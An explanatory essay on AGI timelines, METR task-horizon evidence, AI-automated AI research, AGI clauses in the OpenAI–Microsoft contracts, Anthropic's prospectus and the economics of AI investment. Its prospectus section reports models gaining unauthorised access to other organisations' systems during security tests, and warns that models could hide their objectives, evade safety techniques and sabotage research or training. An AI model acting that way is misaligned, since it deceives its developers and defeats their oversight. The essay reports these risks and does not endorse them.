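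Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on conditions like these. If so, the acceleration is real but depends partly on what labs choose to train for.

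More compute will not sustain the trend forever either. If labs quadrupled the compute in their largest training run every year and the price of compute did not fall, the cost of that run would rise from $1 billion to about $1 trillion in five years. Better chips and methods delay the point at which runs become too expensive. But anyone who extends the trend by several years also assumes that somebody will pay for it, or that better methods will make the extra spending unnecessary.

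### Real tasks are messier than test tasks

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many people who share METR's graph take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself says an 8-hour horizon does not imply that AI can automate jobs. Its tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can check whether they were completed successfully, whereas most jobs involve other people and are not scored automatically.

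Even in programming, work that passes an automatic check can fall short of what an employer wants. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test.

OpenAI's figures on its own research show the same gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That would put the 50 per cent horizon for this work at a few hours at most, not a week. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

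Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80 per cent success. For a given model, METR's method would imply a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI found on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google found. Critics objected that some real tasks are impossible. This objection is strong at 80 per cent, because no model can reach that rate at any task length if a quarter of the tasks employees hand over are impossible. It is weaker against OpenAI's 46 per cent success rate, unless about half the tasks were impossible.

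If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would only delay automation, by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. However, Naam also finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's graph. If that continued, the gap would keep widening, and progress on the tests would be a poor guide to progress at work. Four months at one company is too little evidence to show whether it will, but this comparison is more relevant to full automation than another point on METR's graph would be.

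### Judgement where success is hard to check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark the answer, as in mathematics and code. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some work of this kind. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

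Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These verdicts are hard to reconcile unless METR's bar is set below the level at which a model becomes useful. They do suggest improvement, but they don't show how fast it is. METR can count how many times time horizons doubled in a year, but the move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" might cover most of the distance to an expert's judgement or only a small part of it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

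### Learning on the job

METR times people who are skilled but new to the task, like a contractor on the first day. It therefore warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean eight hours of an experienced employee's work. If a newcomer needs five hours for a task that an experienced employee does in one, a model with an 8-hour horizon matches only about 1.6 hours of the experienced employee's work.

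In his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said his main reason for doubting that AGI was close was that language models don't improve with practice as people do. He argued that people are valuable at work largely because they improve at it. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each play once and leave. After each attempt, the teacher writes notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument, but no set of notes would be good enough.

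Astra can keep notes, which are probably enough for remembering facts. Labs could teach a model skills by retraining it on records of its own work, and every copy could then use what one copy had learned, an advantage no human workforce has. But METR measures time horizons by starting each model afresh on an unfamiliar task, so its results cannot show whether a model would be better at the job after six months.

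### Physical work

None of METR's tasks involves physical work, but full automation of labour would include the work of roofers and nurses. Software has taken over some physical work. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities without a driver, though roads have lanes, rules and maps that kitchens lack. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that its robots could clean a kitchen or bedroom in homes that were not in their training data. This was important because earlier robots often failed when the room changed. The paper did not show that a robot could clean as well, as fast or as cheaply as a paid cleaner. Its results are also from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best robots can do in late 2026.

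Progress on physical tasks may be slower because practice takes longer and failures do more damage. A coding agent can attempt a problem thousands of times in parallel, and a failure wastes only a little compute. A robot learning to wash up breaks plates, and it can't practise faster than the physical task allows. Simulation helps with learning movement but is less reliable for modelling wet cloth or a frightened patient.

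Factories would then have to build the robots. If manual work needs a billion of them, and factories make 10 million in the first year and double their output every year, the total would reach a billion in just under seven years. This would delay the revenue from automation but not full automation as the surveys define it, because they ask only whether it is feasible, which requires only that such machines could be built.

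### AI doing AI research

If today's methods cannot teach AI to exercise judgement, learn on the job or do skilled manual work, researchers might find methods that can, and AI may soon do much of that research. The labs have published several measures of how much AI already contributes to AI research, but these measures count different things.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" here means that Claude was in charge of the work, under human supervision. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any misjudgments they made about who was leading would affect it.

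*The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. The figure measures effort in 8-hour days. Agents put in about 76 per cent of the total (3.1 ÷ 4.1), but an agent that spends all day on a failed experiment counts as much as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI's people still set the priorities and judged the results. So if agents work three quarters of the hours at one lab and lead a quarter of the work at the other, neither lab is necessarily ahead.

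Neither figure measures how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), according to the speed-up formula for partly automated work. The gain would be larger if AI also helped people with the work they still lead.

METR tried to measure the result directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using confidential evidence. Anthropic redacted most of that evidence from the published version. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.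 The 1.35 from Anthropic's estimate is just inside that range.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts the explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but because of the redactions outsiders can't check whether it rules this out. A second doubling in speed at either company would be much harder to explain as a delayed gain from reinforcement learning.

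Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes automating AI research soon from an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, so progress accelerates even with a fixed amount of compute. Suppose AI's ability first takes 12 months to double. If each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits within 48 months. If each takes a quarter longer than the one before, because good ideas get harder to find, progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. Davidson regards METR's findings as strong evidence for early automation and moderate evidence for an explosion.

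Even if automated research speeds up AI progress, AI might improve mainly at abilities that are easy to measure. An automated researcher can tell within days whether a change lowers a model's loss or raises its coding score, but it would need longer to tell whether the model has become a wiser manager. Automated research would still make full automation more likely, because more researchers would be working on the missing abilities, but those researchers would need some way to recognise success.

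### Forecasts and what they predict

Forecasts that seem to conflict often concern different events. The most optimistic concern AI research itself, which happens on computers and has many results that are easy to check:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | March 2028 (a goal) |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years of November 2026 |
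| Kwa | 99 per cent automation of AI research | About 2032 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | 20 per cent chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) states OpenAI's goal and says the company has already reached an earlier one, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Thomas Kwa's date comes from a simple model he described in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, before most of the year's acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic kept compounding. The table omits this extrapolation because she calls it naive.

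In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind about how far away superintelligence is. Earlier that year, he would have said at least the better part of a decade. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence that AI can go from weak to outstanding within a couple of years in a field where answers can be checked. It is relevant to AI research to the extent that experiments give clear, fast results, but much less relevant to his earlier worry about learning on the job.

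Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 review of explosive growth, gave his forecasts in a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November. Erdil's date of 2040 is ten years later than Patel's partly because they forecast different events, and AI could match the best expert in every field before robots can do every manual job. They also disagree about AI itself, since someone who expected AI to match all experts by 2030 would probably put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 higher than Erdil's 20 per cent.

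## AGI in contracts and share filings

A contract under which payments stop when AGI arrives needs a definition of AGI and somebody to apply it, whereas forecasters can disagree about the arrival date without agreeing on exactly what AGI is. OpenAI had such a contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, from 2019 until April 2026.

### Investing "in the spirit of a donation"

OpenAI created a for-profit company in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for compute and staff. Investors could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI set the cap for the first round at 100 times the investment (OpenAI, 2019, *OpenAI LP*). If an investor put in $10 million and their share of the profits came to $3 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Investors also had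 to agree that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Board members with a financial stake could not vote on payouts.

Hardly any investment returns 100 times the money, so an investor who expected OpenAI to become a good software company gave up almost nothing by accepting a cap at that level. The cap was a significant sacrifice only for investors who believed AGI was possible and would be worth trillions.

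In the operating agreement of the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested, OpenAI warned that the subsidiary might never make a profit and had no obligation to. It advised people to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", a phrase that Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, singled out in an interview with 80,000 Hours. OpenAI explained that nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It was therefore warning investors that their returns might not matter much if it succeeded, in addition to the usual start-up warning that it might fail.

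In spring 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman on stage how OpenAI would make money. He said the company had no idea, but had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, but Altman said he really believed it. Brian Merchant recounts the exchange in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry.

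Merchant thinks the story about AGI took the place of a business model when low interest rates had made investors unusually patient. OpenAI's written announcement supports him on the missing business model, since the company hoped to work out how to create a long-term return "only once we've created safe AGI". This doesn't mean the story was insincere, and Merchant accepts that Altman was answering earnestly.

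Later investors got lower caps than the first round's 100 times. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that OpenAI negotiated caps with each investor, and that Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now". Accounts of Microsoft's cap conflict. Chan Loui put it at 100 times, but OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was not part of the first round. Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, according to planning documents from early 2023 described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times the investment, which fits a single-digit cap much better than a cap of 100 times.

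OpenAI abandoned the caps in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all owners now hold ordinary stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value. The nonprofit then held 26 per cent and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The change has the largest effect if OpenAI builds AGI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used assumptions by the economist Anton Korinek to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion in that case. With its return capped at $92 billion, Microsoft would have received 0.3 per cent of that sum. A 27 per cent stake would be worth about $8.3 trillion, or 90 times as much. The nonprofit would get far less than under the caps, although it has a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

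### The 2019 limit to technology before AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune that licensing would pay for the effort to build AGI, and that OpenAI was not obliged to license any particular technology.

OpenAI's public announcement (2019) described AGI by ability, as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. The contract, which came out as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defined AGI by labour instead. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) gives the definition, which is almost word for word the charter's, with "systems" changed to "a system". An AI that outdid every expert in 20 sciences but could do no other work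 would fit the announcement but not the contract, because scientists earn only a small part of all wages.

The contract requires a single system, so a driverless plough and a milking machine can no longer qualify together, as they could under the charter. The parties still had to deal with other gaps in the charter's definition, including what "most" means and which humans the system must outperform.

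OpenAI left those questions to its own nonprofit board. VentureBeat reported that the board's six members would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. The board could therefore have kept OpenAI's best technology from Microsoft by declaring AGI early, or given Microsoft more to sell by declaring it late. OpenAI also had a reason to wait, because it depended on Microsoft for compute and was unlikely to get more after cutting off Microsoft's access.

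Some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft accepted it because it was far behind in AI in 2019. OpenAI executives later discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would fail the contract's definition, because programming makes up far less than half of the world's paid work. Microsoft could have sued, but a court would have had to interpret "most economically valuable work" with only the contract for guidance.

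### The $100 billion test

A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Reports differ on how this test related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the test was added to the older definition, so a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn the money. Futurism describes a separate declaration of "sufficient AGI". The two versions can give different answers about whether a system counts as AGI.

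Suppose one AI system only chooses which advertisements people see, and makes $25 billion of profit a year. A second system can do any desk work better than a professional. As in the invented economy earlier, desk work earns 60 per cent of wages. Several rivals sell equally good systems, so the price of work that would take a person an hour has fallen to 50 cents, of which compute costs 48 cents. Customers buy 50 billion hours of this work a year, equal to the hours of 25 million full-time employees.

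| | Advertising system | Desk-work system |
|---|---|---|
| Profit a year | $25 billion | $1 billion |
| Time to earn $100 billion | 4 years | 100 years |
| Most economically valuable work | Fails | Passes |
| $100 billion of profit | Passes | Fails |
| Both tests together | Fails | Fails |

If profit is the only test, the advertising system is AGI and the desk-work system, which does the work of 25 million people, is not. If both tests apply, neither system qualifies. The desk-work system would pass both if its rivals disappeared, even if its abilities stayed the same. If it could then charge $5 an hour and sell the same number of hours, it would make $226 billion a year and reach the profit threshold in under six months.

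The reported wording refers to the "ability" to generate profits, so OpenAI could argue that the desk-work system qualifies because it would earn enough at a higher price. Microsoft could answer that no customer would pay that price while rivals charge 50 cents. A judge would have to decide whether to take the rivals into account when assessing the system's ability to generate profits.

The threshold also depends on how much investors put in. If the earliest investors had contributed twice as much under the same caps, they would have been entitled to about $200 billion, and the same AI would have needed to earn twice as much to count as AGI.

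However, the test makes sense as protection for investors. They had taken the early risk, and the test kept OpenAI from ending their rights before its technology could repay them in full. Repayment could have taken many years, because at the time of The Decoder's report OpenAI was losing money and expected its first annual profit in 2029. A late declaration of AGI clearly favoured Microsoft, but perhaps by less than it seems. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

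### An independent panel

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), which announced the change, does not name the experts, explain who would choose them or restate the definition of AGI they would apply.

Verification of AGI would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft would also lose its rights to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. OpenAI therefore still gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But Microsoft no longer risked losing its rights to models and products, which it would keep through 2032, including rights to models built after AGI.

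The revenue share was 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in a year and the panel verified AGI at the start of that year rather than at the end, OpenAI would keep $10 billion that it would otherwise have owed Microsoft. Microsoft owns 27 per cent of OpenAI, so it would indirectly get back about $2.7 billion if the full $10 billion were added to OpenAI's value. Its net loss would be about $7.3 billion.

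The panel could reject a premature declaration, but under the announced terms it had no role until OpenAI made one. OpenAI had one small reason to delay, because until it declared AGI, any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology would be subject to limits on compute. These limits were far above what leading models used at the time, so they probably mattered much less than the revenue share. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself, which the earlier agreement had ruled out until 2030, according to The Decoder.

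On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, in *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026), it assured investors that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", as did the process for deciding whether AGI had arrived. The statement did not repeat the definition, so even an outsider who had followed the news could not tell whether the experts would judge labour, profit or both.

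Amazon's deal may have created a second payment that depended on AGI. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* cites a report by The Information that Amazon's contribution could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. If so, declaring AGI early would have released money from Amazon and ended payments to another partner. Going public was the other possible condition, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI had taken the first formal step towards doing so by June.

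The Daily Star also reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said the real benchmark for AGI would be a world economy growing at 10 per cent. This defines AGI by its effect, and would take much longer to meet than a test based on what a model can do. Nadella may have good reasons for this view, but a later date for AGI also suited Microsoft under the October terms.

### Payments that no longer depend on AGI

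On 27 April 2026, the revenue share stopped depending on AGI. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI agreed to continue its payments through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to an undisclosed total limit. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032, but OpenAI can now sell its products through other cloud companies. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause.

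| Terms | Who decided | What the test measured | Early declaration favoured | Late declaration favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Labour | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, with the risk of a lawsuit | Profit, possibly with labour | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| October 2025 and February 2026 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not published | OpenAI | Microsoft |
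| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Neither | Neither |

The change is weak evidence about when either company expected AGI. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and accepted a limit on its income, partly in return for payments that nobody could end early. This suggests it saw some risk of a declaration of AGI before 2030, because the clause would have been nearly worthless if both companies had been sure that AGI would come after 2032. But Microsoft could have taken that risk seriously without expecting AGI, if it thought its partner might claim to have built it.

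When Brockman welcomed people to "the AGI era" in September, Microsoft's payments no longer depended on whether he was right.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The return on ordinary shares in Anthropic depends on how the business does and does not require anyone to declare AGI. Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US securities regulator in June 2026 and published the prospectus on 26 October. A company selling shares to the public must describe its plans and the risks to investors, and it can be sued if the description is misleading.

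Anthropic's founders write in a letter to shareholders that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can be used for harm as well as good. They present the company as a way to obtain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this.

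Anthropic publicly explained "recursive self-improvement" days after it filed the draft. Fortune (2026) describes this as a process in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without human direction. Two of the company's staff wrote that its development was heading that way and urged the whole industry to pause.

AI that does AI research is therefore both part of the plan and one of the risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If those models pursued the wrong goals, they could undermine the research or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are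 aligned "may decline".

Anthropic also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings.

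Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that the prospectus plays the danger down by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating most failures of alignment as ordinary business problems. Both judgements are reasonable. No normal prospectus mentions the end of humanity, but Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, and a reader who took that figure seriously might expect more than a brief mention. The number of pages is poor evidence either way, since lawyers have good reason to list any risk that might lead to a lawsuit.

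Extinction is also a strange risk for an investor to weigh. A 15 per cent chance of it would lower the expected value of Anthropic's shares by 15 per cent, but it would do the same to shares in a supermarket chain, so it gives nobody a reason to sell one and buy the other. Smaller disasters, however, could hurt Anthropic in particular. The company warns that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models had already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, although the company found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond the tests.

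A conflict between safety and sales matters to shareholders directly. Anthropic tells them that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that model abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company also admitted in a September draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Shareholders who want higher profits could use that admission to argue for spending less on safety.

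### From automating the economy to automating AI research

Anthropic made a more direct claim about labour while raising money privately in 2023. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained that April, it predicted that its future models could begin to "automate large portions of the economy". It also argued that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

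The first claim is close to a labour-based definition of AGI, but looser. "Large portions" might be a fifth of all work, and "begin to" sets no date for finishing, so the claim was too vague to write a payment clause around. Investors could still see from it where the money would come from, because a company that automates work can charge for it. "Closing the loop" describes how Anthropic means to produce better models, but not who will buy them.

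The prospectus makes the second claim in a different form. In 2023 the advantage was supposed to come from training the best model first, and now it is supposed to come from AI that speeds up the next round of research. Either way, an investor has to believe that a lead will grow and that rivals can't copy it. So far the evidence for this is poor. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research by then, as METR's assessment suggests, the gain was not enough to stop a competitor from catching up.

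## The argument for spending heavily on AGI, premise by premise

Anthropic's shareholders are betting that AI will earn far more than it does now. The case for paying for that in advance has five premises:

1. The world's wage bill, the total paid to workers in a year, is enormous.
2. AI will soon do a large share of the work that those wages pay for.
3. The companies that sell the AI will keep enough of its value as profit.
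4. Buying compute early secures a place among those companies.
5. Building too little costs more than building too much.

If any of the first three premises is false, there is little profit to be made. If either of the last two is false, a company can wait and buy compute later.

### What the leaders have said

Dwarkesh Patel put human wages at about $50 trillion a year when he interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Amodei did not dispute the figure, and said he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. A month earlier, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) had predicted "double-digit GDP growth", which would soon make the potential payoff larger than today's wages.

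Several leaders have said that AI will be able to do the work soon. Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment company SoftBank, said "AGI is coming very, very soon" on 21 January 2025, at the launch of the Stargate data-centre project. Hanna and Bender (2025) quote him in *The Myth of AGI* and also report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested autonomous AI scientists could help eliminate all diseases within five to ten years. Amodei gave roughly even odds that his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would exist within one to three years, and at least 95 per cent within ten. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) predicted in *Built for broad benefit* that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. Most of these statements are about science and research, which account for a small part of all wages.

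Amodei has made the most detailed case for the third premise, that sellers will keep enough of the value. He expects three or four companies to share the market, as in cloud computing, because entry costs so much.

In its January statement, OpenAI supported the fourth premise by predicting that AI's usefulness will "scale directly with compute power". In his principles of April 2026, Sam Altman defended the company's huge data centres as necessary for making powerful AI widely available, according to heise online. That is a reason for somebody to build them, but not for OpenAI to build them first. Anthropic went further in its 2023 pitch to investors, claiming that competitors would be unable to catch an early leader.

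Two leaders have stated the fifth premise almost in those words. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much, partly because Alphabet could use spare data centres for other things. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. Both companies have very profitable advertising businesses, which could pay for a mistake that would bankrupt a company with no other income.

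### A worked example with $60 trillion of wages

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, also put the world's labour income at around $50 trillion. A round $60 trillion fits a world economy of about $120 trillion in which workers receive half of all income. The first three premises then give a simple formula:

expected yearly profit = wage bill × share of work × share of value kept × chance of success

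Suppose AI does 10 per cent of the work, its sellers keep 20 per cent of the value as profit, and the chance of all this happening is 20 per cent. The expected profit is $60 trillion × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20, or $240 billion a year. Over five years that is $1.2 trillion. If the profits start only in the fourth year and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, those five years of expected profit are worth about $680 billion today.

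These sums are for all AI sellers together, so four equal companies would each expect $300 billion before discounting. They are also averages of two outcomes, which in the example are earning nothing (80 per cent likely) and earning $6 trillion (20 per cent likely).

If the sellers keep 2 per cent of the value and not 20, the five-year total drops from $1.2 trillion to $120 billion. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold change in any of them would have the same effect. The input that matters most in practice is therefore the one whose true value could be furthest from the guess. The ranges below are rough judgements, and each row changes one input while leaving the others alone:

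| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | $60 trillion | $50–65 trillion | $1.0–1.3 trillion |
| Share of work AI does | 10% | 5–30% | $0.6–3.6 trillion |
| Chance of success | 20% | 10–50% | $0.6–3.0 trillion |
| Share of value kept | 20% | 1–30% | $0.06–1.8 trillion |

The share of value kept is the least known input and the one that changes the total most, by a factor of 30. Tests of paid work and surveys of forecasters give some evidence about the share of work and the chance of success, but there is much less evidence about profits because no company has yet sold AI that does a tenth of the world's work.

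The share of the value that the seller keeps depends on the price of AI work and the profit margin. If AI does an hour's work for 40 per cent of the old wage and half of that price is profit, the seller keeps 20 per cent of the value. If competition cuts the price tenfold, to 4 per cent of the wage, and half is still profit, the seller keeps 2 per cent, which is enough to turn the optimistic version of the example into the pessimistic one.

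The inputs also affect one another. A discovery that makes AI much better at office work raises the chance of success, but if it is easy to copy, it lowers the share of value that any seller can keep. An investor who estimates each input separately and multiplies them can miss this link and overestimate the return.

### The GATE model of how much to invest

The worked example treats the arrival of capable AI as a matter of chance, although spending more on AI may bring it sooner. Epoch AI built a model called GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, to include that effect. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts:

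- **Compute.** Spending on chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", which is processing capacity adjusted for the efficiency of the hardware and software.
- **Automation.** Training on more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The compute left over runs "digital workers" that do them.
- **Production.** Digital workers, people, machines and natural resources produce the world's output, and part of that output pays for more compute.

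The third part feeds into the first, so more output funds more compute, which automates more tasks and raises output again. Users can change the inputs, including how much compute full automation would need, how quickly research gets harder, how much extra it costs to expand fast, and how strongly tasks depend on one another.

An imaginary planner then chooses how much the world should invest, aiming to maximise people's consumption over time but giving less weight to consumption far in the future. Potlogea and Ho report that, under the standard settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion. That was about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion announced for Stargate.

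The size of the wage bill explains most of this. If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, spending $25 trillion would pay for itself by bringing the date forward six months. But GATE's planner counts every dollar of benefit, whoever receives it. If AI companies kept only 2 per cent, they would earn $1 trillion a year and would have to bring the date forward by 25 years to recover the same $25 trillion. GATE has no competing firms or prices, so its result shows what the world might gain but cannot support the premise that sellers will keep enough of that gain to justify their spending.

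Potlogea and Ho tried to explain why nobody invests $25 trillion. They adjusted the model to account for research by one developer also benefiting others, and the figure for 2025 barely changed. They then added uncertainty, with an even chance that AI could never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks. With both changes, the best investment fell from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, still far above actual spending. They say they don't know the main reason for the gap, but think the result should make people somewhat more inclined to believe the world invests too little.

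In the model's standard version, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of that at about one in a thousand, and Potlogea and Ho also think it extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin object more fundamentally to the S-shaped curve that converts compute into automated tasks, because its shape has little justification and everything else in the model depends on it. They also criticise the use of a single number for how easily any task can replace any other, which implies that trimming hedges and driving buses are related in the same way as washing hair and cutting it.

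The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, admired how it distinguishes better chips, which help only those who buy them, from better software, which also improves the chips people already own. But he objected that the model keeps the relationship between people and AI fixed. An AI that does an expert's routine work makes the expert more valuable, but a later one might replace the expert. Two other points he made count against the view that the world invests too little. Companies may invest too much when they are racing for a monopoly, and they ignore harms to others, such as losing control of weapons.

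The model leaves out shortages of training data and the robots needed for physical work, so it may overstate the case for investing. It also leaves out AI's effect on other technologies, so it may understate the case. Potlogea and Ho are somewhat reassured that the model is criticised in both directions, but errors in opposite directions need not cancel out. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, advises against treating its outputs as precise predictions. It also says the model assumes AI can eventually do any task, given enough compute and innovation. The standard version therefore takes the second premise for granted.

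### Who gains when AI gets cheaper

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. He used five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a difficult science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this pace to the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

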